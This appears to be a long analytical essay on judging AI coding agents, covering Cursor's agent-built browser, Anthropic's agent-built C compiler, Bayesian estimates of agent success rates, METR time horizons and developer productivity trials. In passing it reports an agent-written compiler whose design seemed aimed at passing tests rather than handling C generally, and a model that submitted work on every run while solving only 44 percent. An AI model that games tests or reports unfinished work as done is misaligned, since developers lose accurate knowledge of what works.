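These percentages depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. Two of them discussed the labels until they agreed, so we don't know how often they would have agreed working separately. They also had no independent standard for what an unbiased developer would have done. Pasting in code without reading it may be careless, or sensible if running it will immediately show whether it works. The "humanisation" label covered developers who typed "Please" or "Thank you" to a chatbot, which is surely a minor error at most.

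Developers undid 29.8 percent of the model-related actions that carried a bias label and, by the paper's counts, about 29 percent of those that did not. If the labels picked out real mistakes, the gap should have been larger. One exception was "fixation", or sticking to an initial assumption despite contrary evidence. Developers undid 43 percent of the model-related actions with that label. The other biases may still do harm, because some biased decisions may have caused trouble only after the session ended.

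Zhou and colleagues also showed 22 other developers scenarios based on the sessions. For 14 of the 15 categories, at least half of them said the behaviour harmed development. Developers evidently recognise these habits, but a survey of opinions cannot establish how common they are. The study is a useful catalogue of ways to misjudge a model's output, but the 56.4 percent is not a reliable error rate.

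### A browser in a week

In January 2026, Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, announced that its agents had built a web browser. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents worked for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote on X that the browser "kind of works". His post received more than 6 million views, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

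Nobody steered the agents during that week, but people had done a lot of work beforehand. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) is an interview with the Cursor engineer responsible for the browser, who had begun it as a side project in November. Lin gave the agents the published web standards and taught them to compare screenshots of their pages with correct versions. Cursor had also tried and abandoned other ways of coordinating the agents, and Lin writes that the prompts needed "extensive experimentation". *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (Software Improvement Group, 2026) cites an estimate of 10 to 20 trillion tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, which would have cost several million dollars at list prices.

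Two days after the announcement, a pseudonymous developer tried to build the browser from the published code and got 34 errors. The developer also found that none of the last 100 saved versions compiled cleanly (embedding-shapes, 2026, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*). Lin later told Willison that Cursor had let the agents save code with small errors because requiring every version to compile would have slowed them all down. That may be a sensible way to run thousands of agents, but it meant that outsiders could not check the demonstration when it was attracting the most attention.

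Cursor soon added build instructions, and by 19 January the browser ran. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, loaded Google's home page and found it mostly correct, apart from details such as a huge plus icon near the search button. JavaScript, which many websites need to work, was off because one agent had disabled it while others were still building that part. Cursor described the browser as built "from scratch", but the agents had used an existing library for some page layout. Lin conceded that they perhaps should have written it themselves.

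Software Improvement Group, which sells code analysis, gave the browser's code 1.3 stars out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5 percent of systems it sees. The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* quotes Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer, who found it impressive that the browser worked at all but called it "definitely not a good browser engine".

Goldman's article in Fortune ran under a headline saying that the agents had built and run a browser for a week "with no human help". In the article, Goldman calls the result buggy and incomplete, and quotes a Cursor engineer who would not yet give up Chrome for it. Goldman does not mention the failed builds, the borrowed library or the months since November. A reader who remembers only the headline will remember that the agents worked for a week without help, but not that the browser was buggy and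 incomplete.

### A compiler for $20,000

A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions a processor can run. In February, Anthropic announced that a team of 16 agents had written one for the C programming language. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the agents wrote 100,000 lines in two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000 in Claude usage. The compiler could build the Linux kernel for three processor families, and it passed 99 percent of the tests in most standard test suites.

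Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who ran the project, says most of his effort went into the tests and other feedback that let the agents work without him. When they reached the Linux kernel, all 16 kept hitting the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini then wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the new one. If the resulting kernel failed, the problem was in the selected files, so different agents could work on different bugs. The $20,000 does not include Carlini's time or the decades of work behind GCC.

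He also lists the compiler's defects. It relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and GCC's tools assembled and linked the program in the demonstration video. The code it produced with every optimisation on was less efficient than GCC's with every optimisation off. Towards the end of the project, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked.

Compiler specialists were impressed, but with reservations. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who built the widely used Clang compiler, calls the compiler "real progress" and compares it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. But Lattner also found design choices that seemed aimed at passing the tests rather than handling C in general. Regehr (2026) cites results from two tools that generate random test programs, in which the compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one and 5 of 101 from the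 other. Random programs are stranger than most human code, so everyday error rates should be lower, but even a much lower rate would be alarming in a compiler.

*CCC vs GCC* (2026) reports that the compiler at first failed on "Hello World", the one-line program that beginners write, because it could not find some standard files. This is a small configuration fault, but failing at something so easy might lead someone to dismiss the whole project. Analytics Vidhya's *Claude Agents Just Built a Fully Functioning C Compiler*, whose headline continues "With Zero Human Input", stresses that the compiler's tests went well beyond "Hello World". InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) was slightly more careful, using "Almost" to qualify the claim that no human intervened.

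Most retellings also leave out why these projects suited agents. Browsers and C compilers both have detailed public specifications and existing products that show correct behavior. Lattner argues that AI coding systems do best where success is easy to verify, and that they are unusually good at rewrites and migrations. So the compiler is better evidence that agents can handle the developer's test migration than that they can handle her billing change.

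### What an anecdote can establish

Stories like these matter because one working example is enough to refute the claim that agents cannot do something at all. Earlier in January 2026, Willison had predicted that somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029. After trying Cursor's browser, he wrote that his prediction might have been off by three years.

An anecdote is more informative when someone has given the same task to several models. Carlini used the compiler project to test each model in the Claude 4 series. Earlier Opus models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, was the first to produce one that passed large test suites, but that compiler could not compile any large real project. Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. This was not a controlled experiment, since Carlini was also learning how to manage the agents, but it is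 much better evidence than a single success.

Other developers also noticed a jump in what agents could do around the end of 2025. Lin's browser came from experiments with the models of that period, and a colleague at Cursor told Goldman that engineers now need to revisit their assumptions every few months. These reports came before controlled trials could confirm a jump, since trials such as METR's take months to run, and by then developers may be using different models. Carlini and Lin both worked for companies that sell agents, so it is reasonable to discount their reports somewhat. But a developer who ignored every such report until a trial appeared would probably have spent months underestimating her agent. The reports seem to have been right that agents had improved, though they are a poor guide to how much.

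Public code also lets people check a story for themselves. embedding-shapes found the browser's build errors in only two days, and anyone could repeat the check. This critic was still willing to use coding agents. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes how embedding-shapes then spent three days directing a single agent to build a browser of about 20,000 lines. It could display real web pages, using the operating system's own tools for text and images but no outside Rust libraries.

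## How much does one success say about the next task?

The developer can use a record of the agent's successes and failures to estimate, at least roughly, how often it will get changes like the billing one right. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to decide which results belong in the record and whether they concern the same kind of work.

### Five out of five

Suppose the agent completes test migrations with some fixed success rate *p*, and that before seeing any results the developer considers every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely. Under this assumption, called a uniform prior, the developer expects the agent to have a 50 percent chance of completing its first migration.

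She then watches five migrations, and all of them succeed. If the tries are independent, an agent with success rate *p* succeeds all five times with probability *p*⁵, which is about 3 percent for an agent at 50 percent and 59 percent for an agent at 90 percent. By Bayes' rule, she weights each possible rate by that probability. The area under *p*⁵ between 0 and 1 is 1/6, so multiplying by 6 turns the weights into a probability distribution, 6*p*⁵. The average of *p* under this distribution is 6/7, or 86 percent. In general, *s* successes in *n* tries give an estimate of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so a single success gives 2/3, or 67 percent.

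After five successes, the chance that the agent's true success rate is below *x* is *x*⁶, so there is still a 5 percent chance that the rate is below about 61 percent. After a single success, the chance is *x*², which leaves a 5 percent chance that the rate is below about 22 percent, so one success is quite compatible with an agent that usually fails.

With billing code, she may care more about how high the failure rate could be. If that rate is *q*, the probability of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *q* that makes this probability 5 percent. For small *q*, (1 − *q*)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿ𐞥, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. After 30 successes in a row, the bound is still about 10 percent, and she would need about 300 to bring it down to 1 percent.

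These estimates assume that she can tell which runs succeeded. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work every time, but an independent check found that it had solved the task in only 44 percent of its runs. If the developer overlooks half of all failures, a run looks successful with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)/2, and five apparent successes justify an estimate of only 73 percent. Forgetting failures can distort the estimate even more. If there were actually seven migrations and she has forgotten the two that failed, the estimate should be 6/9, or 67 percent, the same as after a single success.

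### When only the successes get posted

Suppose ten people try the same task with an agent that succeeds 30 percent of the time, and anyone who succeeds posts about it. The chance that all ten fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent, so at least one post appears 97 percent of the time. With an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time, a post is practically certain.

Seeing a post therefore hardly helps a reader tell the two agents apart. A reader who thought the strong and weak agents equally likely should put the chance that the post is about the strong one at just under 51 percent. If the reader had instead picked one of the ten people beforehand, and that person had reported a success, the estimate should have risen from 50 to 75 percent, because the strong agent is three times as likely to succeed.

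A single success story is weaker evidence of competence when many people have tried the agent. If an agent succeeds 5 percent of the time, the chance of at least one success story is 40 percent when ten people try it and more than 99 percent when a hundred do. The number of posts would be informative only to a reader who knows how many people tried. Ten users should produce about nine posts with the strong agent and about three with the weak one.

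### Possible or reliable

A selected success can still prove that an agent is able to do something. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an agent can't do a certain job at all, and that otherwise every success rate is equally likely. She expects it to succeed 25 percent of the time. If the agent then succeeds once, her estimate should rise to 67 percent, because she now knows it can do the job. A second success raises the estimate only to 75 percent. So it is reasonable to be struck by a first success, as Willison was by Cursor's browser, if the doubt was about whether the job could be done at all.

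Sometimes an agent only needs to succeed occasionally. If a test can reliably recognise a correct answer, a developer can run the agent eight times and keep a version that works. An agent that succeeds 30 percent of the time will succeed at least once in eight tries 94 percent of the time. But if the agent makes eight different billing changes that go straight to customers, every one has to be right. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time will get all eight right only 43 percent of the time. It would need to succeed about 98.7 percent of the time on each change to have a 90 percent chance of getting them all right. Jarmak recommends choosing whether to score repeated trials by at least one success or by all successes according to how failure would work in actual use.

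The calculations above assume that every run is independent and has the same success rate. This is often a poor assumption for repeated runs on one task. METR runs each test task six times. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, a 2025 model, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If the agent succeeds on mixed tasks half the time, it also succeeds on a randomly picked task half the time. After one success on a task, there is a 2/3 chance that the agent always solves that task and a 1/3 chance that the task is mixed. The chance of another success on the same task is therefore 2/3 + (1/3 × 1/2), or 83 percent. For a different task of similar length, the chance is still 50 percent, assuming that success on one task doesn't change the odds on another. Rerunning the test migration would therefore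 make the developer more confident in that migration but add very little to their confidence in the agent.

### From migrations to billing code

In practice success on one task usually does say something about others, and the question is how much. Let *c* be the chance that two task classes share one success rate. If they do, the 86 percent estimate from five clean migrations applies to both. If they don't, the migrations say nothing about the second class, and the developer is back at her prior of 50 percent. Her estimate for the second class is

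*c* × 86 + (1 − *c*) × 50 percent.

For a migration to another, similar testing framework, *c* might be 0.9, which gives 82 percent. For billing changes, *c* might be 0.2, which gives 57 percent. At 0.2, the chance that the true rate is below 61 percent rises from 5 percent to about 50 percent.

Watching more migrations won't raise the estimate for billing much. After a hundred clean ones it is still only 60 percent, because the 80 percent chance that the two classes are unrelated hasn't changed. A single billing change that she checks carefully and finds correct raises the estimate from 57 to 73 percent. Most of the rise comes from direct evidence about billing, but the success also raises *c* from 0.2 to 0.3, because a success is more likely if the two classes are alike.

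The weakest part of this calculation is the 50 percent prior, which is probably too pessimistic for ordinary coding jobs given how good agents are in late 2026. Suppose she instead starts from an average of 80 percent for each class, held about as firmly as if she had already seen ten results. Five clean migrations then raise her estimate to 87 percent for migrations and, with *c* at 0.2, to 81 percent for billing. So a developer may well be right to expect a good result on the billing code, but her reason should be what she knows about current agents in general, because the five migrations raised her billing estimate by only one point.

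Real task classes are rarely identical or wholly unrelated. Migrations and billing changes both require the agent to find the right files and leave the rest of the program working, so *c* is only a crude measure of how much they overlap. On how much authority to give an agent, Jarmak takes the strict position that evidence does not transfer between classes of action. That seems too pessimistic as an estimate of ability, but it makes more sense as a rule for actions that nobody can undo, where a wrong guess about *c* could be far worse than doing a few extra checks.

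### How success varies with the kind of work

OpenAI's internal figures give some idea of how much success rates can differ between classes of task. From 1 August to 18 October, the rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). At 79 percent, a researcher would see five clean monitoring jobs in a row 31 percent of the time. A researcher who then applied the 86 percent estimate to serving code would be 61 percentage points too high.

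Longer tasks were harder for the agents, though the difference was smaller. The agents finished 35 percent of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13 percent in March, and 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks, up from 23 percent. As EconoTimes notes, OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegated since March, so the increase doesn't measure capability alone. The success rate would rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers stopped delegating jobs that agents kept failing, and the increase would understate the improvement if they started delegating harder ones.

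These rates also count only work that agents finished without human help, so some of the remaining 75 percent of serving-code tasks presumably succeeded after a person stepped in. In its September report, OpenAI said that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. An AI classifier judged whether tasks had succeeded, and the analysis left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. This is much better evidence than an anecdote, but it isn't a controlled test.

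The public AIDev dataset collects pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub, and several groups have analysed how often project maintainers merged them. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the merge rate ranged from 84.0 percent for chores (routine maintenance) to 55.4 percent for changes meant to improve performance, with documentation at 82.1 percent and new features at 66.1 percent. For most task types, the agents differed from one another by much less than this 29-point range, so the type of task would often be more useful than the choice of agent for predicting whether a pull request is merged.

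It's less clear that the differences reflect ability. Maintainers may review documentation changes less critically than code changes, as *Comparing AI Coding Agents* acknowledges. They may also merge faulty code or reject working code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises an analysis of rejected agent pull requests in which most rejections were due to reviewers abandoning the request, duplicate requests, and failing builds or tests. An abandoned request is weaker evidence of a fault in the agent's work than a failing build is.

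Overall merge rates vary so much between studies that they are almost useless for predicting the next result. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) started with 11,048 closed pull requests from projects with at least 500 GitHub stars, and maintainers had merged 61 percent of them. In a different sample, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that reviewers accepted 83.8 percent of agents' pull requests and 91.0 percent of people's. Even for GitHub Copilot alone, one analysis of AIDev gives 68 percent, while *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) gives 45 percent. The lower figure seems to be an average across task types that gives rare types the same weight as common ones, but I doubt that explains the whole difference.

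Differences between task types also depend on the platform. In Android apps, *On the Adoption of AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that maintainers accepted every translation change, 88 percent of interface changes and 75 percent of fixes, but a smaller share of new features, restructurings and build changes. In iOS apps, it found no clear differences between types. All these pull requests also seem to come from agents of around 2025, so a team would do better to keep its own record than to rely on these percentages.

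### What a time horizon adds

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizons, which sort tasks by length instead of type. The gap between the horizons at 50 and 80 percent success shows how quickly reliability falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent.

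Both numbers come from one fitted curve, and together they determine the rest of it. In METR's model, the odds of success on a task that takes a person time *t* are (*h*/*t*)ᵇ, where *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An 80 percent success rate means odds of 4 to 1. Since the 50 percent horizon of 137 minutes is 5.48 times the 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, 5.48ᵇ must equal 4, which makes *b* about 0.81. The curve therefore gives 90 percent success, or odds of 9 to 1, for tasks of about 9 minutes, and 99 percent success for tasks of about half a minute.

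The last figure only illustrates the shape of the curve. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Still, a developer who needs an agent to be right 99 times in 100 should give it far smaller jobs than its 50 percent horizon suggests. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends using the 80 percent horizon to decide how much work to hand over without review. That is better than using the 50 percent horizon, but it still means one failure in five, which is far too many for billing code.

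Horizon estimates have grown a great deal since GPT-5 and become much less precise. Metavert gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50 percent horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. That interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved nearly everything in METR's test suite, which contained few very long tasks. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

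Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of statistical method. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered some recent horizons by up to 20 percent. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that systematic errors in the estimates of human working time could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling rate of horizons barely changed in any version of that analysis. METR's data are therefore good evidence that agents are improving quickly, but much weaker evidence about whether a particular agent can do a particular ten-hour job.

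Even specialists can underestimate that improvement. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50 percent horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

Task length can also mislead a developer about which jobs are harder. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AIs hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes, but rose steadily with length after that. A success on a half-hour job is therefore only slightly more impressive than a success on a five-minute one, while a success on a five-hour job is much more impressive.

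She also needs to count the hours as METR does. On its time-horizon page, METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelance contractor who doesn't know the project could do in two hours. If she wrote the billing system herself, a change that takes her twenty minutes could easily be a two-hour task on this scale.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this makes horizons a very poor guide to real jobs. He compares a projected 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026 with one of about 12 minutes that he calculates from OpenAI's internal data.

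Part of this gap comes from how the figures were produced. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from a general index of AI capability, because METR had published no such measurement. OpenAI's data include whatever researchers happened to ask for, and some of those requests may have been impossible. Still, Naam is probably right about the direction of the gap. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results are substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

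### Are abilities becoming more correlated?

If an agent's abilities rose and fell together, *c* would be close to 1 and the developer could safely generalise from the migration. People already tend to assume something like this about AI. Whether this assumption is becoming true depends partly on how "correlated" is defined.

Suppose three successive models succeed at migrations 40, 60 and 90 percent of the time, and at billing changes 10, 20 and 35 percent of the time. The two success rates are strongly correlated across the models, so a single index of general capability would rank the models correctly. But the gap between the two rates has grown from 30 points to 55, so generalising from migrations to billing has become riskier. A developer usually works with one agent at a time, so the gap within that agent matters more to her than the correlation across models.

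Such gaps may persist because developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as it often can in coding and maths. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update extended its tests to much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress on checkable work stayed on its exponential trend, but the models remained weaker on work that called for judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

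METR (2026) drew a similar distinction in its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks but, with some uncertainty, thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test of six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, the research organisation that published it. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its general capability index. These results show that a high general score doesn't guarantee good work of every kind. They don't show whether the gaps are growing or shrinking, which would require comparable scores on both kinds of work for several generations of models.

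In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had the highest average merge rate, at 83 percent, and the most even results across task types, with a standard deviation of 6 points compared with 13 for two of the other agents. Perhaps stronger agents perform more evenly across tasks. But Codex's pull requests also received far fewer reviews than Copilot's, so its even results may reflect how the code was reviewed as much as the code itself.

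OpenAI's figures for task length are ambiguous in a different way. Between March and October, the gap in completion rates between two-to-four-hour tasks and longer ones grew only from 10 to 11 percentage points, but it shrank in relative terms. Agents were almost twice as likely to finish the shorter tasks in March and only about a third more likely in October. The figures also compare tasks of different lengths, while the developer needs to compare tasks of different kinds. OpenAI's breakdown by kind of work would be much more useful to her if it were repeated for several generations of models.

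Generalising from one success could become safer even if success rates on different kinds of work became no more correlated. If an agent succeeds at least 95 percent of the time at every kind of work, no two kinds can differ by more than 5 points, and a developer who treats them alike will seldom be far wrong. Agents may already be close to this for many routine jobs. But the remaining differences matter where mistakes have serious consequences, and they are hard to notice from experience. For example, an agent that gets 95 percent of billing changes right has a 36 percent chance of completing twenty in a row without a mistake.

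## Can developers tell how much an agent has helped?

The developer believes the agent saved her most of a week on the test migration. She knows the agent took an hour, but she is only guessing how long the job would have taken her by hand, and she can't find out now that it is done. Anyone who estimates how much time an agent saved has to make the same kind of guess. Researchers can check these guesses by letting people use AI on some tasks and not on others. When METR did this in 2025, experienced developers were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time.

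### A coin flip for every task

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects were large and mature, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for accepting changes. The developers listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and split up anything that would take more than about two hours. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. Between February and June 2025, the developers, whom METR paid $150 an hour, completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

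Developers who were allowed to use AI could choose their own tools or use none. Most worked in Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best coding models at the time. Cursor already had an agent that could search and edit files and run commands, but its models were far weaker than today's.

Before each coin flip, the developer forecast how long that task would take with and without AI. These forecasts implied that AI would cut the time by 24 percent. In an exit survey, the developers estimated that AI had cut their completion times by 20 percent overall. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer.

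The researchers calculated the 19 percent slowdown by dividing the expected time with AI allowed by the expected time without it and subtracting 1. The raw averages give a larger slowdown, 34 percent, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder according to the developers' forecasts, and the researchers corrected for that.

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and, at the study's average slowdown, 119 minutes with AI allowed. A developer who thinks AI cut the time by 20 percent must believe the task would otherwise have taken about 149 minutes. The developers recorded their own working times, so they knew roughly how long each task had taken. They were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they overestimated by roughly half how long the same work would have taken without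 AI.

The believed saving of 20 percent and the measured loss of 19 percent differ by 39 percentage points. This perception gap is better established than the slowdown, because it would still be 22 points if the true slowdown were only 2 percent, the bottom of the confidence interval. However, the exit estimates came from only 16 people. The small drop from the forecast of 24 percent to the exit estimate of 20 percent also means little, because the forecasts were for single tasks and the exit survey asked about all of them together.

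People who had never worked on the projects made the same mistake. Becker and colleagues described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts, and offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate prediction. The economists predicted a 39 percent time saving and the machine learning experts 38 percent. So the developers' error can't be due only to how it felt to work with the tools. Much of it may have come from an expectation about AI that they shared with these experts and that weeks of experience did little to change.

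### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and unclear evidence on the other ten. They caution that the trial was too small to reveal much about any single explanation.

The developers already knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to contribute. They lost more time on the kinds of task in which they rated themselves expert. AI could be a real help on unfamiliar work. A developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at points such as saving a change) thought it had saved three hours. The projects were also big, and much of what a contributor needed to know was not written down. One developer explained that the model lacked the context to keep a line needed for an odd case of backwards compatibility.

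The tools were unreliable, too. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the code changes Cursor generated, and one wasted at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the work and starting again by hand. In the screen recordings the researchers analysed, developers spent about 9 percent of their time checking and cleaning up AI output and another 4 percent waiting for it.

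But the developers could have stopped using AI whenever it slowed them down. The remaining explanation is that they didn't notice. A developer who believes a tool is saving a fifth of her time has no reason to stop using it, so this mistaken belief probably caused some of the slowdown.

A common objection is that the developers were new to the tools. Only 44 percent had used Cursor before, and a commenter in a LessWrong discussion started by wunan points out that most had spent less than 50 hours with it. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among those who had used Cursor before, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours. These findings answer the objection reasonably well for the first weeks of use, but they don't rule out improvement after several hundred hours.

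The developers also knew they were in an experiment about AI, and several said they had used it more than was sensible. But the slowdown was not clearly different among those who reported using it as usual. Developers with AI may also have done more on each task. They wrote 47 percent more code per hour of forecast work, although this could easily be chance. But developers who said their tasks had grown lost less time than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if extra work explained the slowdown.

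The most important objection is that the setting was unusual. Becker and colleagues raise it themselves, and say their evidence doesn't show that AI fails to speed up most developers. In an earlier trial, described in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and estimated that AI features cut the time it took by about 21 percent, with a wide confidence interval. The two results are compatible, since engineers have much less of an advantage on an assigned task than on a project they have worked on for five years.

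The slowdown therefore applies to a particular group of experts using early-2025 tools, and it does not show how much agents help developers in late 2026. The perception gap concerns how people judge their own work. Better models could narrow or widen it, but better performance alone would not eliminate it.

### A second trial with the keenest users missing

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code were becoming common. Ten of the original developers returned, 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects, and together they worked on more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had changed completion times by −18 percent for the returning developers (interval −38 to +9) and by −4 percent for the new ones (interval −15 to +9). Both estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero.

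METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some of those who expected the most from it refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to put up with the restriction. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

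Holding back tasks can greatly change the measured saving. Suppose AI reduces working time by 5 percent on seven out of ten equally long tasks and by 60 percent on the other three. The average saving is 21.5 percent. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure 5 percent, even if they randomly assign the remaining tasks correctly.

Other problems arose after the coin flip. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who started an agent and then worked on something else found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. METR now thinks AI was likely saving developers more time in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls the trial "very weak evidence" of how much more.

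An outside reanalysis suggests that developers have some idea of where AI helps. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a 6 percent speedup across all tasks and 12 percent on those that developers had expected AI to make much faster. However, 12 percent is still a small gain for tasks they had considered especially suited to AI.

In the first trial's exit survey, developers thought AI was saving them 20 percent of their time. In the second trial, the estimated saving for the ten developers who returned was 18 percent. If that estimate is about right, the same belief that was badly wrong in the spring of 2025 would have been nearly correct by the winter, more because the agents had improved than because the developers had judged them well.

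### Three times as fast, twice as valuable

Technical workers reported much larger gains in a METR survey of 349 people, conducted between February and April 2026 and published in May. The median respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast. The 18 percent time saving in the second trial is equivalent to working only about 1.2 times as fast. The survey answers aren't necessarily wrong by that much, because the two groups and their tasks were different and the trial left out the tasks that AI helped with most.

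METR also asked how much more valuable people's work had become, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed can increase more than value when people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have done. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of her week making a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI makes no difference to the rest of her work. Without AI, her week's tasks would have taken 0.9 + (0.1 × 30) = 3.9 weeks, so she can truthfully say she did them 3.9 times as fast. But she would never have spent three weeks on the website, and it may add very little to her research.

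For the value questions, respondents estimated how long it would have taken them to produce equally valuable work without AI, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without it. The two answers should have been roughly inverses, but METR found a substantial discrepancy. People apparently don't have a stable figure in mind for a survey to collect.

METR's own staff reported the lowest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR leans towards thinking that they knew about the perception gap and so gave lower, more accurate answers. They might also have overcorrected, or have jobs in which AI helps less. At the other extreme, seven respondents gave answers of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It concluded that agents were doing an impressive amount of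 productive work in only one of the seven cases, and it thought even that gain was more in quantity or speed than in value.

The sample is far from representative, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and those who finish a long survey about AI may have stronger views than most. The survey is good evidence of what enthusiastic technical workers believed in early 2026, but by itself it can't show how wrong they were.

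METR has also tried to estimate time savings from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. It used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each transcript. It then divided this by the time the person had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they had typed at least one message. The estimated speedup ranged from about 1.5 times for one person to 13 times for another.

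These figures are closer to upper limits than to estimates of productivity. The transcripts cover only work that people chose to give to Claude Code, some of which they would otherwise have skipped. Someone who works four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is only 2.5 times as fast overall. The person with the highest figure usually had more than two agents running at once. METR's first trial could hardly have captured this way of working, but some of the extra tasks may not have been worth much.

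Several of the staff also estimated their own speedup at the end of a day's work, and all their estimates were lower than the transcript method's. This probably doesn't contradict the perception gap, because the language model tended to overestimate how long the work would take a person, and METR's staff had more reason than most to answer carefully.

### More code, and a little more software

A developer can see the code an agent writes immediately, but she may not see whether it ever reaches a customer. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) tracked work from start to finish at 718 firms, using 300 million records of code changes, tasks and meetings from January 2021 to March 2026. Because the firms adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes over the same period at firms that had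 not. The comparison assumes that the firms would otherwise have developed in similar ways, which seems plausible but can't be proved.

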